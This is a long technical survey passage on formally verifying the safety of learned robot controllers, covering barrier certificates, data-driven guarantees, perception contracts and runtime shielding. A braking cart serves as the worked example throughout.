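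The learned reachable tubes of the previous section approximate V with a neural network instead of a grid. Training brings the two sides of the equation closer together in sampled states, but a small average error over the samples does not limit the error in any particular state. A positive output therefore no longer proves that the state is safe, and Lin and Bansal's statistical correction bounds only the fraction of unsafe states.

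For small systems, a network verifier can restore the full proof. It has to check, for every state in a bounded region, that a positive value of the learned function always means a positive margin, and that one step of the closed loop never leads from a positive value to a non-positive one. If both hold, a robot that starts with a positive value stays safe indefinitely, and the learned function is a barrier certificate for the modelled system. VNN-COMP 2025 included twelve such problems for systems with two to six state variables, with the dynamics and the policy built into the network being checked. α,β-CROWN proved six of them and refuted the other six.

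### Where the disturbance set comes from

All of these methods take the range of disturbances as given, and the proof holds only if the real disturbances stay within that range. In 10 of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks, only the starting state is uncertain and the physics is exact. The other two are the aircraft example, which allows a choice of pilot accelerations, and a wheeled vehicle with an acceleration error of at most 0.0001 in either direction. JuliaReach treats this error as constant, which is easier than allowing it to vary. These choices are reasonable for comparing software, but they would not support a claim about a physical robot.

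One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces the equations of a simplified quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle the network more easily. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but its proofs apply only to that network. Extending them to an actual quadrotor would require bounds on how much the network differs from the equations and how much the equations differ from the quadrotor.

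Engineers can take a disturbance range from a component's data sheet, from measurements with a safety factor, or from experience. They can then check the range by conformance testing. They record the real machine's motion, compute the set of motions the model allows from the same starting state and commands, and check that the recorded motion stays within that set.

Suppose the engineers assume a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² and test the cart in an empty hall. Under this model, a cart moving at 2 m/s can travel at most 0.75 m in the first half second of braking. One recording shows 0.80 m, a deceleration of only 1.6 m/s². The model is therefore wrong, and the proof based on it no longer applies to this cart. If the distance sensor is accurate to 1 cm, the deceleration could have been as low as 1.52 m/s². Widening the assumed range to include that value raises the worst stopping distance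 at 2.1 m/s to 1.45 m, so the engineers would have to make the cart brake earlier.

If the engineers have allowed for sensor error, any recorded run that leaves the predicted set means the model is wrong somewhere, but even if every recorded run stays inside, a future one may not. If 299 randomly chosen runs all stay inside, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs under the same conditions will leave the set. The proof covers the runs that stay inside, so the collision rate is also at most 1%. Testing the complete robot in 299 trials without a collision would give the same bound, and both bounds apply only to the kinds of floor that the engineers tested.

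Conformance tests still have practical advantages over counting collisions. They don't need a person standing in front of the cart, and each recording shows how close the cart came to the edge of the predicted set. After a software update, the engineers can verify the new policy against the same model and may be able to reuse the old recordings, because these describe the brakes and the floor. But to reuse them, the new policy must stay within the tested speeds and commands. If it brakes twice as often, for example, the brakes may get hotter than in any of the recordings.

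## What finite data can prove when the dynamics are unknown

A conformance test checks equations that engineers already have, but often they have only recorded transitions, each giving the robot's state at one moment and its state a moment later. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of articles on guarantees from such data at a few hundred. Many of these articles fit a barrier certificate to the transitions.

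### A function that stays positive

A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions:

1. h(x) > 0 in every starting state.
2. h(x) ≤ 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If h(x) > 0, then h(x′) > 0 in every state x′ that can come next.

Safety follows by induction. The robot starts with a positive value by condition 1, and the value stays positive from each step to the next by condition 3. No unsafe state has a positive value by condition 2, so the robot never enters one. This proof covers any number of steps but requires checking only single steps, whereas computing a reachable set requires tracking the robot's possible states through time.

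For the cart, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to a person who stands still, v is the cart's speed, and a is a deceleration that the engineers believe the brakes can always achieve. The value of h is the gap that would remain if the cart braked from now on at exactly a. Suppose the real deceleration is b. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v and v²/(2a) shrinks at the rate vb/a, so h changes at the rate

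v(b/a − 1)

This rate is never negative if b is at least a. With a = 2 m/s², the cart has h = 0.2 m when it starts braking at 2 m/s, 1.2 m from the person. Before that point, the cart is moving at the same speed but is farther away, so h is larger. If the floor allows braking at 2.5 m/s², h rises to 0.4 m by the time the cart stops. On a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s², h falls to zero while the cart is still 0.8 m from the person, and the cart then hits them.

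Engineers can check the first two conditions without knowing how the cart moves. Condition 3 is harder to check because it concerns the dynamics and has to hold in every state where h is positive. Samari and colleagues add that although a valid certificate proves safety, failing to find one does not usually show that the robot is unsafe.

### A floor that matches every measurement

Now suppose the equations are unknown and we have only N observed transitions. If the robot will pass through a state that is not among those observed, there are possible dynamics that are identical to the real ones except in a small region around that state, where the next state is unsafe. These dynamics match all N observations, so a procedure that uses only the observations cannot distinguish them from the real ones. If it certifies the real robot, it also certifies a robot with the unsafe dynamics.

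More data does not help, because any finite number of observations leaves gaps, and the altered region can be small enough to fit into one. Assuming that the dynamics are smooth does not help either, because a smooth change can still fit into a gap if it is steep enough.

Suppose engineers run a friction meter over the last 1.2 m of floor in front of the person and take a reading every 10 cm. At every measured point, the floor has enough grip for the cart to decelerate at 2.5 m/s² or more, which would stop it within 0.8 m. A slick patch between two readings would not show up in the data. One 8 cm patch would do little harm, since the cart would stop only 8 cm later. But the readings are also compatible with an 8 cm patch in each of the 12 gaps. The cart would then have grip for only 24 cm of the 1.2 m and would hit the person at about 1.67 m/s.

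Real floors are hardly ever like that, but people know this from experience, and the readings contain no evidence for it. A safety proof from data needs such knowledge as a premise, unless it guarantees less than safety in every state. Samari and colleagues sort the published guarantees into those that assume a limit on how fast the dynamics can change, those that assume a structural property such as monotonicity, and statistical ones that allow exceptions.

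### What a Lipschitz constant adds

For the floor, let the Lipschitz constant L be the most that the available deceleration can differ per metre. Every point on the cart's path is within 5 cm of a reading, so the deceleration at any point is at least

2.5 − 0.05 L

If L is 5 per second squared, the cart can brake at 2.25 m/s² or more everywhere. It then stops within 0.89 m, and the barrier certificate with a = 2.25 is valid. If L is 50, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, so it guarantees no braking. On the worst floor that L = 50 allows, grip falls to zero midway between each pair of readings, and the cart hits the person at 1 m/s. The cart needs at least 1.67 m/s² to stop in time, so the proof works for L up to about 16.

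Denser readings can make up for a large constant. With L = 50, a reading every centimetre brings the guarantee back to 2.25 m/s². That takes ten times as many readings along a line, and the number of readings in a grid multiplies with each further quantity that affects the grip.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use the same idea to learn a certificate for systems without random disturbances. For a system with two state variables, they join the sampled states into a mesh of triangles and search for a barrier function that is linear on each triangle. At every corner, the function has to meet the one-step condition with a margin of

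b × L × c

Here b is the steepest slope that the barrier function may have, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, including differences in the control input. The margin covers all the unsampled states inside the triangle. The resulting guarantee contains no failure probability. The theorem shows that in every state of the safe set some permitted input keeps the system inside the set, but not that a particular learned policy will choose such an input.

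With random disturbances, even a safe robot may have some chance of failing. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use a function B that is never negative and is large where the robot is in danger. It is at most 1 in every starting state and at least λ in every unsafe state, and from any state its average rise in one step is at most c. Then

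Pr(the robot becomes unsafe within H steps) ≤ (1 + cH)/λ

The average of B after H steps is at most 1 + cH. Because B is never negative, it seldom gets large when its average is small. With λ = 100 and c = 0.01, the chance of an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 2%.

This bound applies to a whole rollout, but only if the limit on the average rise holds in every state. Salamati and colleagues check it in sampled states and use a Lipschitz constant to extend it to the rest. The number of samples needed grows as a power of that constant, with the number of state variables as the exponent. Doubling the constant multiplies that number by four for a system with two variables and by 4,096 for one with twelve.

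*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) builds a table of probabilities instead of using barrier functions. The software divides the state space into cells. For each cell and each possible input, it simulates many single steps from points in the cell and draws a box around each resulting state. The size of the box is the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the starting point to the farthest point of the cell, so the box contains the state that any other point in the cell would have reached under the same disturbance.

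The software then counts the boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell to get a lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the boxes that touch the cell to get an upper bound. It then computes the policy that performs best when the probabilities take their least favourable values within these bounds. It outputs that policy and a lower bound on its chance of completing the task safely.

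The method needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, but the simulator may be a black box. It certifies the policy it builds, which picks one input per cell, and not a neural network that someone else has trained. Badings and colleagues state that a sound result from finitely many observations requires some knowledge of how regular the dynamics are, as the floor example also suggests.

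### Where the constant comes from

Badings and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge, or worst-case reasoning about a model whose form is known but whose parameters are not. Both are reasonable, but they require part of the model that the method was supposed to do without.

For many robots, a useful Lipschitz constant may not exist. If the grip drops by 1.5 m/s² within a millimetre at the edge of a puddle, the constant is at least 1,500 per second squared, and the readings would have to be about a millimetre apart to guarantee anything. When a gripper touches a cup or a foot hits the ground, the robot's velocity changes almost instantly. A model that treats such an impact as instantaneous has no Lipschitz constant.

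The learned policy adds a further problem, because a constant for the closed loop has to allow for changes in the policy's output as well as in the physics. The cart's policy switches from cruising to braking at 1.2 m, so a millimetre of distance can change the acceleration by 2.5 m/s². The floor example avoids this by applying the constant to the floor alone and treating the braking decision separately, which is possible because the policy is simple. If the policy is a neural network that reacts to shadows and reflections, nobody can write down where it switches.

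Many researchers would therefore like to estimate the constant from data. The obvious estimate is the steepest change between any two observations:

L̂ = max over pairs of |aᵢ − aⱼ| / |sᵢ − sⱼ|

where aᵢ is the deceleration measured at position sᵢ. If neighbouring readings on the floor differ by at most 0.1 m/s², this estimate is 1 per second squared, and the guarantee comes out at a comfortable 2.45 m/s². The floor with 12 hidden slick patches produces exactly the same readings, the same estimate and the same guarantee. Measurement noise aside, the estimate can be too low but never too high, which is the wrong way round for safety.

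Salamati and colleagues mention a more careful version. It takes the steepest slope from each of many batches of data, fits an extreme value distribution to these slopes and uses the upper end of that distribution as the constant. This adds a margin, but it assumes that unobserved slopes follow the same pattern as the observed ones. Their main theorem takes the constant as given, so its confidence level does not include the chance that the estimate is wrong.

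Strong and colleagues argue that assuming a known constant is reasonable because many estimation methods exist. That seems too generous. Their guarantee is deterministic if the constant is correct, but if the constant is estimated, the guarantee can be no more certain than the estimate. One pair of observations with a steeper slope than the proposed constant allows is enough to refute it, but no amount of data can confirm it.

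A Gaussian process expresses smoothness as a probability instead of a fixed limit. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are correlated, and a number called the length scale sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Given some measurements, the process provides a mean and a standard deviation at every other point, and the standard deviation seems to measure how uncertain the prediction is there.

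Suppose engineers expect a grip of about 2.5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then take two neighbouring readings that are both exactly 2.5. Using only these two readings and the usual bell-shaped correlation, they can compute a lower limit that the grip midway between them exceeds with about 99.9% probability.

| Assumed length scale | Lower limit midway between readings |
|---|---|
| 50 cm | 2.49 m/s² |
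| 10 cm | 2.24 m/s² |
| 3 cm | 1.10 m/s² |

The readings are the same in all three rows, so the guarantee depends on the length scale, as it depended on L before. Software usually fits the length scale to the data, and thirteen nearly identical readings tend to produce a long one, so the model is most confident precisely when the readings have missed the slick patches. The 99.9% is also a probability under an assumed distribution of floors, which somebody had to choose. Some theorems instead assume a fixed limit on the complexity of the unknown function, but somebody has to supply that limit. Samari and colleagues class Gaussian processes with the methods that first learn a model and then prove things about it, and they note that the mismatch between such a model and the real system is hard to quantify.

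Structural assumptions are sometimes easier to defend. On a given floor, with the brakes fully on, a cart that starts faster never stops in a shorter distance. One successful stop from 2.1 m/s therefore shows that the cart will also stop in time on any slower approach, if it begins braking at the same spot with the same load. The argument requires no constant, and it holds even if the floor has slick patches, because both carts cross the same ones. But the result does not carry over to another floor or to the same floor after rain.

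### The scenario approach

Without a Lipschitz constant or a structural assumption, a team has to allow exceptions to the guarantee and bound how common they are. If the certificate was fixed in advance, the team can do this by counting failures. Usually, though, the team wants to fit the certificate to the same data that will support the claim. The scenario approach, which control theorists developed in the 2000s, accounts for this reuse of the data.

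Let the certificate have m adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. An optimiser chooses them so that the one-step condition holds for N transitions drawn independently from some distribution. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no misleading local optima, and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

then with confidence 1 − δ the condition fails for at most a fraction ε of new transitions from the same distribution.

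The number m appears because the solution of a convex problem with m adjustable numbers depends on at most m of the sampled transitions, so deleting the others would not change it. Shuffling a new transition in with the N old ones gives N + 1 transitions, of which at most m determine the solution. The new transition can break the certificate only if it is one of these, and the chance of that is at most m/(N + 1). This argument resembles the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, and its bound is an average over data sets. The formula for N gives a stronger result, which holds with high confidence for the one data set the team has.

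For m = 5, ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, N is 3,764. A certificate fixed in advance would need only 1,375 transitions without a violation, so fitting the certificate to the data requires about 2.7 times as many. The transitions must be independent, so consecutive steps from a single rollout can't be counted as separate draws.

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, which is the method's main advantage over filling the state space at a fixed density. However, that number can still affect N through m. A polynomial with one coefficient for every combination of twelve variables has 4,096 coefficients, which makes N about 822,000, though that is still manageable in simulation.

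Fitting a neural network as the certificate is not a convex problem, so this formula does not apply. A more general one replaces m with the VC dimension V, which measures how flexible a family of functions is:

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + V ln(40/ε))

With V = 5 and the same ε and δ, the formula requires 28,337 transitions. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, and at V = 10,000 the formula requires about 41 million transitions.

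### Guarantees for a single step

The induction requires condition 3 to hold in every state where h is positive, because a single exception can let a rollout escape. A certificate with exceptions therefore supports only a claim about one step.

Suppose a team draws states at random from the safe region, observes one step from each, and shows by the scenario approach that at most a fraction α₁α₂ of such steps break the condition. It can then separate the luck of the state from the luck of the disturbance. Take α₁ = α₂ = 5%, so that the overall fraction is 0.25%. If more than 5% of states each had a chance of at least 5% of breaking the condition, those states alone would push the total above 0.25%. So at least 95% of states have a chance below 5%. Written out, the guarantee is

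Pr over data sets [ Pr over states [ Pr over disturbances [ the next state is safe ] ≥ 1 − α₂ ] ≥ 1 − α₁ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The innermost probability is over the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a wheel slip, for a robot in one particular state. The middle probability is the share of states for which the innermost probability is high enough. The outermost is the confidence level. With five adjustable numbers and δ at one in a million, the formula gives N = 15,053.

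This claim doesn't need the barrier certificate. In the usual version of the method, the certificate h may be zero inside the safe region, must be negative outside it, and must keep at least a fixed share of its value after one step. A function that is zero throughout the safe region passes this test whenever all the observed next states are safe. The method therefore succeeds exactly when a plain count of unsafe steps is zero. By the binomial formula, counting gives the same guarantee with only 5,520 transitions.

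A certificate is more useful if it bounds the chance of leaving the safe region separately for each state. Let h be a function of the state that is at least 1 outside the safe region and never negative inside it, and suppose its average rise in one step is at most λ. Then the chance of leaving the region in the next step from state x is at most h(x) + λ, which can be small in the middle of the region and larger near its edge. To estimate the average rise, the team has to observe many steps from the same state under different disturbances. One workable choice that covers 95% of states is to sample 3,764 states with 1,357 repetitions each, or about 5.1 million steps. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody can return a real cart to exactly the same state that many times.

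Neither version shows that a whole rollout is safe. Suppose a cart has no brakes, so it hits the person on every approach. Its distance to the person is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 m, its speed is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 m/s, and each step lasts 0.1 s. The cart hits the person in the next step only if its distance is less than its speed times 0.1 s, which is true of 1% of these states. The test would reject this cart, because about 150 of the 15,053 sampled steps would end in a collision, but the statement "at least 95% of states are safe for the next step" is still true of it.

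The one-step claim is about a state drawn from the sampling distribution, so it may not hold after the first step, when the robot's state depends on the dynamics. The cart without brakes, for example, moves steadily towards the bad 1%. Even a robot that always stays among the good states may have a 5% chance of failing at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of surviving 100 of them could be as low as 0.6%.

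A bound on failure per step also gives a bound for whole rollouts if the team samples states as they occur in operation and their distribution is the same at every step. The chance of failure in a rollout is then at most the sum of the chances at each step, so a bound of 0.25% per step gives a bound of 25% over 100 steps. A team that can run whole rollouts would do better to count failures in those, since 1,375 rollouts without a failure bound the failure rate per rollout at 1% with the same confidence.

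### When the same samples serve twice

These guarantees combine many small statistical claims. It is easy to lose track of which samples support which claim, and some published proofs contain this mistake.

Salamati and colleagues need the average of B over all possible disturbances, which they replace with the average over n observed ones in each sampled state. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that the two averages differ by more than t:

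Pr(difference > t) ≤ s²/(n t²)

where s² is a limit on the variance of B after one step. Their theorem chooses n so that this chance is at most β for one state. It then asserts confidence 1 − β for all N sampled states together. With β = 1% and 1,000 states, the inequality allows ten wrong averages in a typical data set, and a single one can invalidate the certificate. To cover all the states at once by this route, the team would need 1,000 times as many disturbances per state.

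The proof has a second gap. Chebyshev's inequality applies to a function fixed before the disturbances are drawn, but the optimiser selects B using those disturbances, so it tends to pick a B whose observed averages happen to be low. Drawing a fresh set of disturbances after the optimiser has finished would close this gap. Chebyshev's bound is usually very loose, so certificates from this method may well be valid in practice, but the stated confidence doesn't follow from the proof.

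*PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* contains a similar mistake. One of its theorems is a nested claim about most starting states and, for each of them, most moments in time. The proof uses the scenario approach once for the states and once for the times, but with the same sampled times in both. The second use requires times that were not used in the first, so the nested guarantee does not follow. Here too, fresh samples for the inner claim would avoid the problem.

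Methods that build tables of probabilities could easily go wrong in the same way. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) computes an interval for each transition probability, and each interval has at most a β chance of missing the true value. The policy relies on all of the intervals, so the final result uses a union bound, which subtracts β from the overall confidence once for every possible transition. The experiments split a total error probability of 5% among the transitions.

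Badings and colleagues make the same correction in their software. Their pendulum example has 200 × 200 cells and three inputs, which gives 120,000 combinations of cell and input. If each combination had ten possible target cells, there would be 1.2 million intervals, and dividing a total error of 5% equally among them would allow each an error of about 4 in 100 million.

That correction widens the intervals surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 simulated steps from a cell never reach a certain target cell. The upper limit on the probability of going there is about 0.04% if the whole 5% is allotted to that interval, and 0.18% with the correction. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals, so obtaining the Lipschitz constant remains the harder problem.

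## Guarantees for robots that act on camera images

Unlike the controllers in the closed-loop competition, a robot with a camera has to infer distances and speeds from pixels, so a proof about it needs a second model, of how each state of the world turns into an image. One step of the loop is

s′ = f(s, π(c(s, e)))

Here s is the state, such as the cart's distance and speed, and e stands for conditions such as light, fog and clothing. The camera c turns both into an image, the policy π maps the image to an action, and the dynamics f give the next state s′. The methods described so far deal with uncertainty about f. Writing down c would require knowing the shape, surface and lighting of everything in view.

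In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe a proof about a car's braking that assumes the positions of the car and the obstacle are known. They call formally specifying correct perception an open problem. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there was still no established way to model the range of images a robot might encounter.

### Why small pixel changes are the wrong test

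Tools that verify an image network on its own usually start from one photograph and let every pixel change a little. Suppose the cart sees a person whose coat has a brightness of 0.3 against a wall of 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Light fog moves every pixel 30% of the way towards 0.8, so the coat becomes 0.45 and the wall 0.59. To cover the foggy image, the proof has to let each pixel change by up to 0.15. It then also covers an image in which the coat and the wall are both 0.4 and the person is invisible, so a policy could pass only if it also brakes for a bare wall.

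A proof that allows only smaller changes to each pixel may succeed, but it no longer covers fog. It also doesn't cover glare or a new pallet in the aisle, which change some pixels completely. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) similarly object that, for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, pixel noise leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting.

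### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator trained on example images to produce new ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images. The team joined the generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing verification tools can handle it.

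Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. To check whether the generator can produce what the camera will see, they found its closest match to each training image and measured how much the two differed. This check does not cover conditions missing from the training images, which came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator.

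The two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather a given range of them covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. In a task similar to the cart's, a simulated car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. The car receives its exact speed and 20 images a second, each 32 × 32 pixels.

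One study divided all starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, it had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. Almost all of the remaining 1,825 had yet to be analysed. The car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time in about 32% of the grid, which accounts for most of the collisions.

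The proof covers a convolutional network, which is simpler than the network in the original benchmark. The original estimates distance with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, which verifiers handle poorly. In ten hours of computing, the team could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with the original. The convolutional network is less accurate, however, with an average distance error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original.

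Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator's images to the camera's. On images not used in training, the generator's pixels were off by about 12% of the brightness range (root mean square). The proof therefore covers images that resemble the recorded ones, but it may not cover the recorded images themselves. The model does not include fog, rain or dirt on the lens.

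An inaccurate generated image does no harm if the policy reacts to it as it would to the real one. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore penalise their image generator during training when its images change the policy's action. The generator produces only one image for each state, which makes the computed reachable sets much tighter but means it cannot represent changes in lighting. The robot's path with generated images differed from its path with the original images by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the state range in three simple control tasks, and by 4.45% in a braking task. Akella and colleagues' rule for moving from simulator to reality could carry the proof over, but it needs a limit on this difference that holds in nearly every run. The reported figures are averages over 20 starts, and the original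 images also came from simulators.

Engineers can calculate the camera image from the scene's geometry when the scene is simple. Geng and colleagues note that this works for runways and lane markings but not for unstructured surroundings. Software can also build a photorealistic 3D model of a real place from photographs. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider such models promising, but it is an open question whether they can support a sound proof.

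### A limit on perception error

A proof can avoid images altogether if it assumes a limit on how wrong the robot's reading of them can be. Researchers call such an assumption a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions within a safe region R:

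1. Conformance: in every state in R and under all the listed conditions, the robot's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: from every state in R, acting on any estimate in M(x) keeps the robot in R.

Engineers can prove the second condition with the methods used for robots that know their state. They have to test the first condition, which concerns the camera and the network.

The cart starts braking when it estimates that the person is 1.2 m away, and it needs 1.0 m to stop. If the estimate is 0.15 m too long, the person is actually 1.05 m away and the cart stops with 0.05 m to spare. If the estimate is 0.3 m too long, the cart starts braking at 0.9 m and hits the person at 0.63 m/s. A contract that limits the error to 0.15 m is therefore enough to prevent a collision under this policy, provided that the camera measures continuously. At 20 images a second, the cart can travel another 0.1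 m before the next image, which is more than the remaining 0.05 m. The engineers would have to reduce the error or make the cart brake earlier, for example at an estimated 1.3 m.

Miao and colleagues tested a contract on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true distances, the car was safe in all 54. When it relied on two neural networks to find the vehicle and the lane, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, and in none of the others.

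They then used the contract in reverse, with another network that maps each estimate to a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these states. If the cart's estimate is 1.3 m but the true value could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.45 m, the cart would act on 1.15 m and brake. This prevented failures in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average.

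In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the proposed set, so the contract did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a run of 50 images would have a 1% chance of containing no misses. The safety theorem requires the contract to hold throughout a run, so it probably did not apply to many of the rescued runs either, even though they ended safely.

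A contract works best for errors of limited size, but in some of the rain and fog, the detector missed the vehicle ahead entirely. If the cart's camera can miss a person at any distance, the contract has to permit the estimate "nobody there" when a person is 1.2 m away. A cart that keeps driving when it detects nobody then can't satisfy the second condition.

One response is to exclude the conditions in which this happens. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) constructs contracts for a landing aircraft and for a drone that flies through gates. The analysis identifies the states and conditions in which flight is safe, and it can also find dangerous ones, such as a sun low on the horizon. An operator could use the result to set a rule about when to fly.

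### Error rates measured from data

Another response is to accept that large errors occur and measure how often. Peper and colleagues do this in three steps, for a robot whose dynamics and controller are known:

1. Abstraction. They divide the possible states into tiles, collect perception estimates in each tile, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each size of error. Together with the dynamics, this gives a table of which tiles can follow which, with limits on the probabilities.
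2. Verification. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that the table allows, 1 − β.
3. Validation. They collect new data where the robot will work and calculate how strongly these support the view that the error rates there lie within the intervals. This degree of belief is 1 − γ.

The first two steps are meant to give a nested guarantee for the original environment:

Pr over training data [ Pr over rollouts [ the rollout meets φ ] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

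For a new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α. The theorem defines 1 − γ as a probability over data sets, but the method calculates a degree of belief based on one data set and the assumption that all error rates were equally plausible beforehand.

The first case study uses random noise instead of a camera to represent perception error. A simulated agent has to reach a target without hitting either of two walls. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and α = 5%, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the closest of the ten starting points. These bounds are cautious and depend heavily on the tiles. In a separate test, halving the tile width raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98%.

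For validation, the team drew four data sets of 1,000 rollouts from an unchanged environment, where the agent always succeeded. The reported belief was 65% to 78%, and the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. Simply counting successes gives a much stronger guarantee here, because 1,000 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99.7% of the time. The model is more useful for situations that the rollouts did not test directly, such as a different starting point.

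The team also shifted the agent's estimates by 2.45 to 3 units in an arena 12 units wide. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the belief fell to zero in all ten cases. The method therefore detects drastic changes. The team left smaller shifts out of the comparison because it could not say for certain whether they fell outside the model, but an operator would most need an answer in those cases.

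In the second case study, a small car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images in each, the guaranteed chance of reaching the top within 200 steps was 99.91% for a car about four steps from the goal and already moving uphill at top speed.

The stated confidence is also too high in both steps that produce it. The intervals are corrected for the number of error sizes within a tile but not for the number of tiles, so at α = 5% about 50 of the 1,008 tiles could have a wrong interval. The validation step reports the median belief over tiles, but the guarantee holds only if every tile fits. Even a belief of 99.9% in each of 576 tiles would give only 56% for all of them.

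The model also samples a new perception error independently at every step. Suppose the cart overestimates distance by 0.3 m in 5% of images, and the last two images that leave it time to brake come between 1.2 m and 1.0 m. If the errors are independent, both images are wrong in 0.25% of approaches. If low sun causes the errors, it will probably affect both images, so both are wrong in close to 5% of approaches.

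### Verifying a small part of a large policy

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026) leaves camera images out of the safety proof. A large model processes the images and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes these numbers, along with readings from a simpler sensor, such as distances from a laser scanner. Only the small network chooses the action.

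A safety rule specifies a region of sensor readings and the actions forbidden there. The verifier checks the rule for every list of numbers that the large model could send to the small network. If the check succeeds, the small network follows the rule however the large model interprets the camera image.

The team tested this in simulation on a moving disc, a wheeled indoor robot and a four-legged outdoor robot. For the indoor robot they tried two large models, including SmolVLA, a relatively small vision-language-action model. A runtime check replaced forbidden actions wherever the verifier had not certified the network.

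| Task | Safety readings | Certified share | Episodes with a violation, no runtime check | Success without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Position | 99.4% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 laser distances | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 laser distances | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor | Position and heading | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

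With the check on, no task had any violations. A physical version of the indoor robot, with 77.1% of its inputs certified, then completed 18 episodes without a collision, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% when the check was off. Because there were only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the check on could still be as high as 15%.

The certified share is a share of possible inputs, which include both the sensor readings and the large model's numbers. It does not measure how much time the robot spends in the certified region. Some certified inputs may also break a rule, though in simulation these make up at most 0.5% of the certified volume, with 99.99% confidence. If the robot visits some inputs 100 times as often as it would if its visits were spread evenly, the paper's formula for the indoor robot only limits violations in the certified region to about 39% of steps.

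When the large model misreads the scene, the robot may drive to the wrong place, but it should still obey the verified rules on the way. This happened in one physical trial, when a faulty tracker gave the robot a false position and it continued to avoid obstacles. The rules do not cover hazards that only the large model could recognise, such as the paper's example of a glass cup near the edge of a table. The outdoor rules concern only the edges of the work area, so they would not stop the robot from walking into a person.

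The rules can also miss ordinary obstacles. As printed, the main rule against driving forward applies when the three central laser rays all read less than 0.2 m. At that distance neighbouring rays are about 6 cm apart, so a table leg 5 cm thick directly ahead may block only one of them, and the robot may drive on without breaking the rule.

The proof assumes the laser readings are correct, so the sensor with unknown errors is now the laser instead of the camera. On the physical robot, the software records any ray without a valid reading as 3 m, the maximum, so a surface that reflects the beam away could look like open floor. The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken ten times a second, which makes an approaching obstacle seem farther away than it is. For this robot, which moves at about 0.25 m/s, the error is at most 5 cm. At the cart's speed of 2 m/s, averaging five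 scans would add 0.4 m to the distance, twice the cart's margin.

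## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers who cannot verify a large policy can put a smaller program between it and the motors. A runtime monitor checks each action the policy proposes, and a fallback controller, such as one that brakes fully, takes over if the action could lead to harm. The safety proof then concerns only the monitor and the fallback, so the policy can have billions of parameters and change every week without affecting the proof. Control engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it shielding.

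### The switching rule

The monitor needs a set S of safe states that the robot never leaves while the fallback is in control. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, give the standard rule, where x is the current state, π is the learned policy and f gives the next state:

if f(x, π(x)) is in S, use π(x); otherwise use the fallback

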